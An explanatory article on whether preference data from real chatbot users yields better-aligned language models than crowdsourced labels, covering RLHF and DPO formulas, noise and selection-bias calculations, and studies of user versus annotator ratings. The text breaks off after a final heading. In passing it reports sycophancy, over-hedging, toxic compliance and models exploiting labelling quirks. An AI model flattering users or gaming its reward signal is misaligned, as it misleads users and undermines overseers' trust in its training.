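# Does preference data from real users produce better-aligned language models than crowdsourced labels?

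## What is being compared: real users' preferences and crowdsourced labels

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue a document fluently but still be a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Much of this later training uses preference data, which consists of a prompt, one or more answers to it, and a person's judgement of which answer is better or how good an answer is.

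Most published work takes its preference judgements from crowdsourced labels, made by recruited and usually paid annotators who follow a developer's instructions. Chatbots with millions of users provide another source, real-user preference data, which people generate while using a model for their own purposes. Researchers have not settled whether real-user data produces better-aligned models than crowdsourced labels do. "Aligned" loosely means that a model does what people want without deceiving or harming them, but the word covers several properties, and a model can have some without the others.

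The judgements matter a good deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI tuned a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred its answers to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

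### How a preference label changes a model

Take one prompt and two answers, A and B, and suppose a person picks A. To make a training signal out of that choice, developers usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It rests on the assumption that every answer has a hidden score r, and that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves these chances unchanged. Comparisons therefore show which answer people prefer, but not whether either is good. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook known as the RLHF Book, Lambert likewise concludes that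 the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

The older route from here has two stages. In the first, the developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training makes the following quantity small across all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

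The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below, which leads to a larger correction to the model's parameters. After training on enough pairs, the model can score answers that nobody has read. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and built their reward model from about 33,000 prompts.

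The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached, so whatever the contractors cared about reached the model only through the reward model's imitation of them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

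expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily to penalise movement. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones people judged. Without it, the language model can drift into text that scores well for bad reasons, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

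Rafailov and colleagues also found a shorter route, direct preference optimization or DPO. The best possible solution to the goal above has a known form. Write π₀ for the probabilities that the starting model gives to answers and π for those of the tuned model. Then

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Nobody can compute Z in practice. But solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and because Z is the same for two answers to one prompt, it drops out of the difference that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains is a loss that involves the language model alone:

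loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

The method doesn't require training a separate reward model or generating answers during training. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Both routes assume that a hidden score lies behind the choices and try to recover it, without using the identity of the judge. The same code therefore runs on choices from annotators or users. Switching between them changes whose score the training recovers, which prompts it covers, and how noisy the choices are. Theorists summarise the noise as attentiveness, the weight from 0 to 1 that real preference, rather than chance, has in a choice.

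### Where the two kinds of judgement come from

Buying judgements is the older practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment of this kind, used labels from the data-labelling company Scale AI. The researchers sent the company prompts with four candidate answers each, and explained the task through written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. Ouyang and colleagues managed their labellers more closely. They hired contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, used a screening test, trained the people who passed, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The screening partly measured agreement with the researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model follows the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'.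 Developers who write the guidelines for crowdsourced labels generally influence the answers in this way.

Developers differ in how closely they direct crowdworkers. Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents on six families of models in *Decoding Alignment*. He found that Anthropic, for its 2022 work, mainly recruited US workers on MTurk, did not filter them by agreement, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Lambert puts a smaller contract for such data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out a fair part of the early batches.

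Users give feedback in passing, either explicitly or implicitly. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice in comparison mode, where the chatbot occasionally shows two answers and asks which is better. Lambert reproduces a comparison screen that ChatGPT once showed him, with two answers so similar in content that any choice between them would be noisy. Developers have to infer implicit feedback from what the user does next, such as rephrasing the request, correcting a mistake, saying thanks or editing the text.

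Companies keep users' conversations and ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, and even then, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can allow it to train on the whole conversation. Business customers are opted out by default, so the data presumably comes disproportionately from personal use. Anthropic also stores the entire related conversation when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies may use such ratings to train a model directly or only to compare their models, depending on the application, as Lambert notes, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

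### One request, two pipelines

Suppose a woman applying for a hospital job pastes her cover letter into a chatbot and asks for a shorter version. The model can produce answer A, which is 150 words long and drops a paragraph about a career break, or answer B, which is 250 words long and keeps it.

In the crowdsourced pipeline, an annotator on a labelling platform sees a request like hers, with a sample letter from the developer's list. He checks both answers against the guidelines. Both follow the instruction to shorten the letter and neither invents anything, so he picks A, the shorter one. He perhaps marks the preference as slight, then moves on to the next item. The platform records his choice as "A over B", and training on it makes the model slightly more inclined to cut text heavily.

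The applicant would normally see one answer, say A. She knows, as the annotator could not, that the employer has asked about gaps in her record. What she does next determines what kind of data she leaves.

- In comparison mode she sees both answers and picks B. That record is ready for Bradley-Terry, and it points the opposite way from the annotator's.
- A thumbs-down counts against A but names no rival. The developer must find or generate a second answer to make a pair, or use a method built for single ratings, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.
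- If she types "put back the part about my career break", some program or person has to read that sentence and decide that it is a complaint about A and not a new wish.
- She may copy A into her own document and repair it there. Her version would make an excellent "better" answer, but the company never sees it unless the editing happens inside the product.

She may also close the window and leave no judgement at all.

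A user who asks for a cover letter may judge the answers better than a crowdworker would, because the letter is hers. But she could also judge them poorly. She might be tired and click whichever answer loads first, or prefer the one that calls her an exceptional candidate, even though a recruiter would dislike it.

### Five differences at once

The preference data from annotators and applicants differed in more than who provided it. The table lists five differences between the sources, with the clear cases in the top and bottom rows and the mixed cases between them.

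| Source | Who wrote the prompt | Who judges | Why they judge | Which answers they see | Form of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced labels, plain case | The developer, or the makers of a dataset | A recruited annotator | Pay, under instructions | Two or more that the developer supplies | A choice or ranking, sometimes with its strength |
| Paid people who write their own prompts | The annotator | The same annotator | Pay, under instructions | Usually two, from the developer's own models | A choice, often with its strength; sometimes an edit |
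| Annotators who judge real users' prompts | A real user | An annotator with no contact with that user | Pay, under instructions | Several, from the developer's own models | A ranking, plus a checklist of faults |
| Public model arenas | A volunteer visitor | The same visitor | Curiosity, or a task of their own | Two, from different anonymous models | A choice, with ties allowed |
| Real-user preference data | A user with a task | The same user | To get the task done, or to complain | Usually one, from the deployed model; two in comparison mode | A choice, thumb, follow-up message or edit |

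Training one model on data from the top row and another on data from the bottom row changes five things at once, any of which could cause a difference in the results.

The choice of prompts alone may make a large difference to how well a model answers users. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large compilations of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. They compared both with a baseline, a GPT-3 that they had tuned on about 13,000 prompts with example answers by their contractors. The contractors had also written most of those prompts, and only about 1,400 came from customers. Judges preferred the FLAN version's answer to the baseline's on about 30% of further customer prompts (its win rate), and the T0 version's on about 27%. The example answers differed as well as the prompts, so either or both could have caused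 the gap. The prompts are a plausible cause because classification and question answering, which are common in the academic sets, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. The baseline's lead is also evidence in favour of prompts that annotators invent, though the contractors modelled some of theirs on uses that people had named when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. The comparison doesn't show whether using only real users' prompts would have done better.

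The source of the answers being compared also matters. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, which practitioners call "on-policy" data. A company that collects choices inside its own chatbot gets such data with almost no extra effort. An outside researcher who downloads votes from an arena gets judgements of other companies' models, so a disappointing result might be due to that mismatch rather than to the voters.

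InstructGPT is the easiest of the mixed cases to misread. Chalkidis counts prompts from some 41,000 customer submissions among its preference data and wonders how OpenAI gathered comparisons from customers without guidelines or training. But Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors made the comparisons, using prompts that customers had submitted. The contractors had to infer what each customer wanted from the prompt alone, skipped requests that were too unclear, and could not see where the answer would be used. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's reading may differ from what the user meant. InstructGPT is therefore evidence about real users' prompts but not about their preferences.

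Arenas come closer to real use, since visitors write their own prompts and judge the answers themselves. In the best known, Chatbot Arena, volunteers compare two anonymous models. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that open platforms like this can over-represent researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialised countries. In OpenAssistant, a volunteer project with over 13,000 contributors, 89% of the annotators identified as male and the median age was 26. Arena visitors may also be testing the models, for example with a riddle, rather than seeking help with something they need, such as an application due soon.

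Paid workers who write their own prompts know what they meant, as users do, but they have to think of something to ask. The workers who produced Anthropic's 2022 data could chat about any topic. For the harmlessness part of the data, they had to provoke harmful answers and then mark the more harmful of the two, which is far from ordinary use.

Lambert treats it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should always judge the answers, and he credits the question to the researcher John Schulman. People who judge answers to their own questions may reward agreement, which would encourage sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. But leaving the judging to someone else would exclude conversations of several turns, because they need a person there to continue them. These conversations are a large part of real use. *WildChat*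 (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million real conversations with ChatGPT models, and about 41% of them have more than one turn.

### Three meanings of "better aligned"

There are at least three ways to test whether a model tuned on real users' preferences is better aligned than one tuned on crowdsourced labels, and their results may differ. The first test is which model's answers users prefer at the moment they read them. The second is which model's answers are rated higher by informed third parties who have time to check them and no stake in the conversation. The third is which model flatters users less and does less harm, including harm to people outside the conversation. For example, an applicant could like a cover letter that inflates their record, a recruiter could rate it poorly, and it could count as deception of the employer under the third test.

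InstructGPT shows such splits within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers ultimately cared most about those. The finished model usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. It also hedged too much on simple questions, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility. A careful reviewer might approve of this hedging even though someone who wanted a plain answer would not.

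Each source should therefore do best on the test that most resembles it. Users' choices should help most with producing responses that users like immediately, and may do worst on sycophancy, which has appeared in deployed chatbots. Labels from annotators with good guidelines should do better on accuracy and harm, and worse on what a particular person needed. The experiments could contradict these expectations.

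The choice of evaluator also needs care. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. A good score then shows that the model has fitted those people's judgements, but not that the judgements capture what matters, and training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. Ouyang and colleagues partly checked for this with contractors who had produced none of the training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for those inside it. These results offer some reassurance that the models had not just learned the quirks of individual contractors. But the new contractors came from the same vendors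 and did the same job, so the check could not reveal a difference between annotators as a class and users. Tuning a model on users' clicks and then scoring it by users' clicks has the same problem.

### Why the question is still open

Comparing the two kinds of data directly requires a large set of real users' judgements, and the companies that have one seldom release it. Zhao and colleagues describe records of actual use as mostly proprietary. They built *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations, and they published the transcripts with some location and browser data. Researchers who want preferences from those transcripts have to infer them from users' follow-up messages.

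Crowdsourced data from the large developers is scarce as well. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with "fully open human preference data released with the methods used to collect it". His claim concerns only the release of the full data together with the collection methods, and he himself names NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent human preference sets released for models. Among the developers of the six model families in Chalkidis's survey, only Anthropic has published preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from the 2022 work, but Claude itself is a closed model. Ziems and colleagues describe two academic and industry efforts that recruited more widely. PRISM drew on paid participants from 33 under-represented countries, and Meta's Community Alignment had 15,000 participants from five countries. The people in all these sets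 were recruited, so for judgements from people who came on their own account, researchers have mainly had the arenas.

Companies publish little about their preference data, partly for privacy reasons, since a thumbs-down can come with an entire personal conversation. Competition is another reason. Chalkidis finds that companies treat preference data as valuable private property and that their documents have become less informative since 2023. Lambert adds that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. Developers also increasingly use language models as judges, and Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. Academic researchers can get crowdsourced labels more easily than real users' preferences, because a university group with a large enough grant can commission its own labels but cannot commission millions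 of people to use its chatbot for their own purposes.

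## What theory predicts about noisy users, biased samples and scale

Even without a large public set of users' judgements, researchers can work out how such judgements should behave under stated assumptions. The most obvious worry about users is carelessness, since nobody trains them, pays them or checks their choices. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, turned this worry into a formula for comparison mode. Suppose a user sees answers A and B to her prompt, and let p be the share of all people who would prefer A. Cai and Li assume that she picks A with probability

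P(picks A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where η is her attentiveness. At η = 1 she picks A as often as the whole population would. At η = 0 she tosses a coin, however good or bad the answers are. A user with η = 0.5 in effect judges properly half the time and clicks at random the other half.

### The price of inattention

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, fully attentive users pick A 60% of the time, users with η = 0.5 pick it 55%, and users with η = 0.2 pick it 52%. The lead over an even split is the only evidence that A is better, and it shrinks in proportion to η, from 10 points to 5 and then to 2.

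The random scatter in the count hardly changes. With n choices split almost evenly, the standard error (the typical distance between the observed share and the long-run share) is about 0.5/√n. For the lead to be twice the standard error, a developer needs 100 labels from fully attentive users, 400 from users with η = 0.5, and 2,500 from users with η = 0.2. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/η².

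A popular chatbot could plausibly collect 25 clicks for less than the cost of one paid label. If carelessness were the only problem with users, their data should do badly in small experiments and catch up with paid labels in large ones.

Real users presumably vary in how carefully they choose, so it is useful to know who is careless. Suppose half of them are fully attentive and half choose at random. Average attentiveness is then 0.5, so a developer who pools everyone's choices needs four times as many labels as one who uses careful annotators. A developer who could identify the users choosing at random and drop their labels would need to collect only twice as many.

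### Finding the attentive users

Companies that hire annotators can test them with questions whose answers are known, or have several people judge the same pair of answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use such repeated judgments. They infer the likely true preference for each pair from all the votes on it, estimate how often each annotator departs from it, and give reliable annotators more weight. In comparison mode, each pair usually has one judge, and a company can't plant test questions in a private conversation. Cai and Li instead generate the two answers with models of unequal quality and measure how often each user picks the better model's answer.

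1. Measure the gap between the models. Let μ be the average share of people who prefer model A's answer over a typical range of prompts. Cai and Li suggest that experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate it.
2. Count each user's choices. Averaged over her prompts, the formula implies that she picks model A's answer at a rate of 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). If μ is 0.9 and she picks model A's answer in 35 of 50 comparisons, her rate is 0.7 and her estimated η is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.
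3. Allow for luck. The standard error on that estimate is about 0.16, so Cai and Li also use information from the other users, through a procedure called expectation-maximization. It begins with a guess at how attentiveness is spread across all users. It then calculates how likely each level of η is for each user given her choices, adjusts the overall spread to match, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.
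4. Rank the users by estimated attentiveness, drop those at the bottom, and run DPO on the choices of the rest.

When the two models are equally good, μ is 1/2 and the term containing η vanishes, so everyone picks model A half the time whether or not they read the answers. A small gap in quality hardly helps. At μ = 0.55, the same 50 choices give an estimate of η, which lies between 0 and 1, with a standard error of about 1.4. The method also requires knowing something about μ beforehand. A user who picks model A's answer 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or almost random (η = 0.2) with μ = 1.

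Developers usually draw both answers from the model they are training, which makes μ exactly 1/2. So to use Cai and Li's method, they would have to deliberately show some users a worse answer.

Another problem is that attentiveness, as defined, amounts to agreeing with the population. The job applicant who wanted the longer cover letter had a good reason that other people couldn't see. If model A tends to write short letters and most people prefer them, each well-informed choice she makes of a longer letter lowers her estimated η. The filter may therefore discard people with unusual needs along with careless ones, even though personal knowledge is the main reason for wanting users' judgements. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by subject, or using a reward model to estimate a separate μ for each user. Either would help with unusual prompts, but a reward model trained on crowdsourced labels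 would reintroduce the annotators' tastes.

### What the simulation found

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. With probability η (their attentiveness), users picked the answer that an existing reward model scored higher; otherwise they picked at random. In one setting, η was 0.98 for 80% of the users and 0.2 for the rest. The answers came from the 7-billion- and 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. Cai and Li kept the 80% of users who ranked as most attentive and used their labels to tune a 7-billion-parameter base model.

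On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the tuned model's win rate over the base model was 63% without the filter and 67% with it. On prompts from HelpSteer3, the filter raised the win rate from 67% to 73%. Cai and Li ran eight such comparisons, covering two base models, two sets of prompts and two distributions of attentiveness. The filter raised the win rate in all eight, by 1 to 8 percentage points.

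They also varied the gap between the models that wrote the answers. With μ at 0.98 or 0.74, the filtered data gave a win rate of 64%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, while a filter that used the users' true attentiveness reached 67%. The filter's failure at equal quality therefore lowered the win rate by about 8 points here.

The simulation used no real users, and the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the finished models. It therefore shows that the filter can remove the kind of noise that Cai and Li added, but not whether careless users really choose at random or whether careful users judge better than careful annotators.

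### Noise and bias

Coin-tossing is noise: the errors point in both directions and cancel out as labels accumulate. If one answer is clearly better, a user with attentiveness η gets the label wrong with probability ε = (1 − η)/2, which is 25% at η = 0.5. A variant of the training method called robust DPO corrects for this when ε is known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

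[(1 − ε) × loss(label as given) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

The divisor 1 − 2ε equals η. The guide puts most annotation noise at 5% to 20%, which corresponds to an attentiveness of 0.9 to 0.6. Dividing by η restores the signal to full size but magnifies the random scatter by the same factor, so the developer still needs about 1/η² times as many labels.

With a fixed amount of data, noisy labels produce a worse model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tuned a small Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. A reward model compared the result with a model tuned on the original labels, so a score of 50% means no harm. Ordinary DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of the labels reversed and 34.5% with 30% reversed. Robust DPO, which was given the true share of reversed labels, recovered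 part of the loss, scoring 49.4% and 40.0%. Reversing 30% of labels corresponds to η = 0.4, so by the 1/η² rule 19,852 such labels carry about as much information as 3,200 clean ones.

Luo and colleagues' method gives less weight to labels that contradict the model being trained. It scored between 53% and 55% at every rate of reversal, but it also scored 52.8% when no labels had been reversed, so much of its advantage over ordinary DPO is unrelated to the added noise. They also prove a limit on how accurately any method can detect reversed labels one at a time. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even a detector that knows the true scores of both answers will misjudge whether that label was reversed 27% of the time when the scores differ by one point, and 5% of the time when they differ by three.

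Unlike noise, biased errors lean the same way, so more data only reinforces them. Users might skim long answers and assume that they are thorough, or favour answers that flatter them. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a reversed label depends on the content and on how the two answers relate to each other. Cai and Li likewise expect attention to drop when answers are long. Careless users add noise if they choose at random, but bias if they choose the longer answer. Developers can easily turn some biases into noise, for example by shuffling the answers' positions so that a user who always clicks the left-hand one is in effect choosing at random.

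Methods that correct for random noise help much less with bias. In a simplified simulation, Luo and colleagues measured error as the angle between the learned preferences and the true ones. Ordinary DPO had an average error of 0.38 when labels were reversed at random and 0.59 when the reversals depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers. Of six methods designed for noisy labels, the best had an error of 0.57 on the second problem. With correct labels, the error was 0.15.

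### Where the two sources cross

As a toy case with both noise and bias, suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of people who prefer A to B. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, and the variance of one careful yes-or-no label is at most 0.25.

Let crowdsourced labels have a bias of 0.05 and full attentiveness. Let users have a smaller bias of 0.02 but an attentiveness of 0.5, which the developer knows and corrects for. The correction multiplies the variance by 1/η² = 4. With n labels from each source, the errors are

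crowd: 0.05² + 0.25/n = 0.0025 + 0.25/n

users: 0.02² + 1/n = 0.0004 + 1/n.

The two errors are equal at about 357 labels, where 0.75/n = 0.0021. Crowdsourced labels give the better estimate below that number, and user labels do above it. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points, first for these biases and then with the biases swapped.

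| Labels from each source | Crowd, bias 0.05 | Users, bias 0.02 | Crowd, bias 0.02 | Users, bias 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| 357 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

With the biases swapped, the error from user labels can't fall below 5 points, however many the developer collects, and 120 crowdsourced labels are enough to beat that. With the original biases, 477 user labels beat any number of crowdsourced ones.

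All these numbers are illustrative. A language model learns a vast number of related preferences at once, so 357 doesn't indicate how large a real experiment should be. The crossing point also depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to about 2,900 labels if users' attentiveness is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and to about 1,600 if their bias is 0.045 instead of 0.02. The developer also needs the right value of η. If 70% of people prefer A and η is 0.5, users pick A 60% of the time. A developer who wrongly believes that η is 0.6 will estimate the share at 67%, and more data won't reduce that 3-point error.

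The toy case does show that a comparison at one dataset size can't settle which source is better at another. Crowdsourced labels could be better with a few hundred examples and worse with a million, even if the small study had enough statistical power to detect a difference.

Whether real users' choices or crowdsourced labels are less biased depends on which of the three meanings of "better aligned" the developer intends. Even if the target is what users prefer as they read, their recorded choices can be biased because not everyone responds.

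A developer with access to both sources doesn't have to choose. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, study how to combine a small set of trusted labels with a very large set of biased ones. If there are n trusted labels, the best weight to put on them is

B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the bias of the cheap labels and S is the variance of a trusted label that the cheap labels can't account for. Taking B = 0.05 and S = 0.25, the trusted labels should get half the weight when there are 100 of them and 91% when there are 1,000. Frankel and colleagues' cheap labels come from a language model, and their analysis concerns the updates made during training rather than a single probability. The same reasoning should still apply to users' clicks, provided that the developer has some trusted labels against which to measure the bias.

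### Who leaves feedback

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. This selection bias can mislead a developer even if every rating is honest and careful.

Suppose that 620 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user and 380 do not, and that 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The company receives 31 thumbs-up and 76 thumbs-down, and concludes that 29% of its answers are good, when the true figure is 62%. If these rates stayed the same, it would still get 29% with ten million conversations.

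Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) ran a more detailed version of this calculation in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took UltraFeedback answers that GPT-4 had already scored and counted 62% of them as good. They then simulated users whose willingness to respond varied by topic, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. Only 26% of the ratings they received were positive. A standard correction that reweights the ratings by topic raised the estimate to 38%.

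More elaborate statistical models didn't help by themselves, because the same ratings fit both a good system with harsh raters and a bad system with typical ones. Morandi and Viswanathan got close to the truth only by adding rough outside knowledge of how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. This gave an estimate of 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. Their suggestion that operators can read these response rates off their own dashboards seems optimistic, since a dashboard shows how many users gave a thumbs-down but not how many dissatisfied users stayed silent.

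Their study is about measuring a system's quality, and how the problem affects training depends on the kind of feedback. It carries over to single ratings, because users' decision to respond depends on the answer. In comparisons, a surplus of dissatisfied users matters less, since each of them still has to choose the better of two answers. But the users who respond may have different tastes from those who don't. If 45% of all users prefer the longer answer but 60% of those who respond do, the model will learn to write at length, and collecting more responses will make this mistake look more certain without correcting it. Topics on which people like to give feedback will also count for more in training than in ordinary use.

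Crowdworkers are also a selected group, because they are the people who accept this kind of work at the pay on offer. But a developer that finds its annotators are mostly young men can recruit other people. To address selection among users, it would have to persuade a random sample of those who normally ignore the feedback buttons to respond, then compare their choices with those of users who already respond.

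### Which preference pairs teach the most

So far every label has counted equally, but some pairs are more useful in training than others. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), the theoretical guarantee on a tuned model's accuracy depends on properties of the data as well as on the rate of wrong labels. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, examined which properties matter. They show that, if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss gives each answer y a probability proportional to

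π₀(y) × (w(y) / l(y))^(1/β),

where π₀ is the starting model, and w(y) and l(y) are the probabilities of y among the chosen and the rejected answers. This result doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. Pan and colleagues also show that, in their idealised setting, an excellent answer that never appears in any pair gets no push at all.

They argue from this that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, and they tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They sorted five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt by a reward model's score, then measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge and corrects for length. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen answer from the second-worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected answer from the second-best to the worst, while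 always using the best as the chosen answer, raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%. In a further test, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers while keeping the chosen answers identical added about one point.

This finding limits what users and annotators can contribute, because neither normally writes the answers. Someone who carefully judges two mediocre answers still supplies a mediocre example. The finding also has mixed implications for Cai and Li's method, which pairs a strong model with a weak one. When the user chooses well, the weak model's answer is rejected and should do little harm. But if a careless user clicks on that answer, DPO trains the model towards it.

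Pan and colleagues also tested a version of DPO with fixed, high-quality chosen answers and rejected answers that the model generates as it trains. In theory this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. On UltraFeedback the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8%. If this holds more widely, the most valuable data a user can provide may be a better answer, such as the applicant's own corrected letter, rather than a choice between two answers.

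## Do users and annotators judge answers differently?

The calculations so far used assumed levels of noise and bias for users and annotators. Researchers can measure part of both without training a model. They can show a user's conversation to an outsider and compare the two verdicts, or ask the same person the same question again later. Most of the "users" in these studies were paid to talk to a model, and only the arena voters came on their own.

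### Rating someone else's conversation

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya et al., 2025), 39 MTurk workers held 314 conversations of about 20 messages each with GPT-4o or a Llama model. In half, the participant described an emotional experience, such as an upcoming move, and the model was supposed to respond with empathy. In the other half, they discussed an assigned topic, such as the piano. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they liked the conversation, how consistent the model was, and how closely its way of speaking matched their own. For 96 of the conversations, three other workers answered the same questions and were told to judge as if they were the user.

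Numaya and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare how much users and outsiders liked the same conversations. The correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the factual ones, and only the second figure was statistically significant. One participant, who was excited about moving out west, rated their conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders gave it 3.67 on average.

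Users' and outsiders' ratings differed most clearly on style. Users' ratings of how much the model talked like them correlated with their liking at 0.75 and 0.67 in the two settings. Outsiders' ratings of the same thing correlated with users' liking at −0.19 and 0.19, so they were almost no use for predicting it. Outsiders' best predictor was their rating of consistency in the factual conversations, which correlated with users' liking at 0.47, higher than the ratings they gave when trying to put themselves in the user's place. Outsiders could apparently tell when the model became inconsistent, but not whether its style suited the user.

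Some of this gap is probably an artefact. The same participant rated both style and liking in one sitting, and someone who enjoyed a conversation may score everything about it highly. The outsiders also agreed poorly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was below 0.25 on every question. At an alpha of 0.25, the average of three raters can't be expected to correlate above roughly 0.7 with anything, and at 0.05 the limit is below 0.4. More raters per conversation would raise that limit, but they still wouldn't know anything more about the user.

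Outside annotators also have trouble identifying writers' emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares the emotions people reported for their own posts with the labels outside annotators gave those posts. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0 to 0.45. The study covers posts rather than chatbot answers, but an annotator who misreads the writer's mood will struggle to judge whether a reply suits it.

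Giving an outside judge facts about a user does not ensure that it can predict which answer the user will prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with a language model as the judge. Its 87 participants compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. The researchers kept 821 judgements. An LLM judge with access to the same facts predicted participants' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalised answer much more often than they did. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%. A small model fitted to other participants' choices reached 72.8%, so the choices had a pattern that the judge missed. A human annotator might have used the facts better.

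*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for someone. A language model played the user and was given a full statement of what that user needed. Its satisfaction ratings separated successful from failed results better than those of an LLM judge outside the conversation. Two people who rated 990 results, also from outside, agreed more with the outside judge than with the simulated user. Knowing the need therefore helped, but real users don't have their needs written out for them and can get bored.

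### How far outsiders disagree with each other

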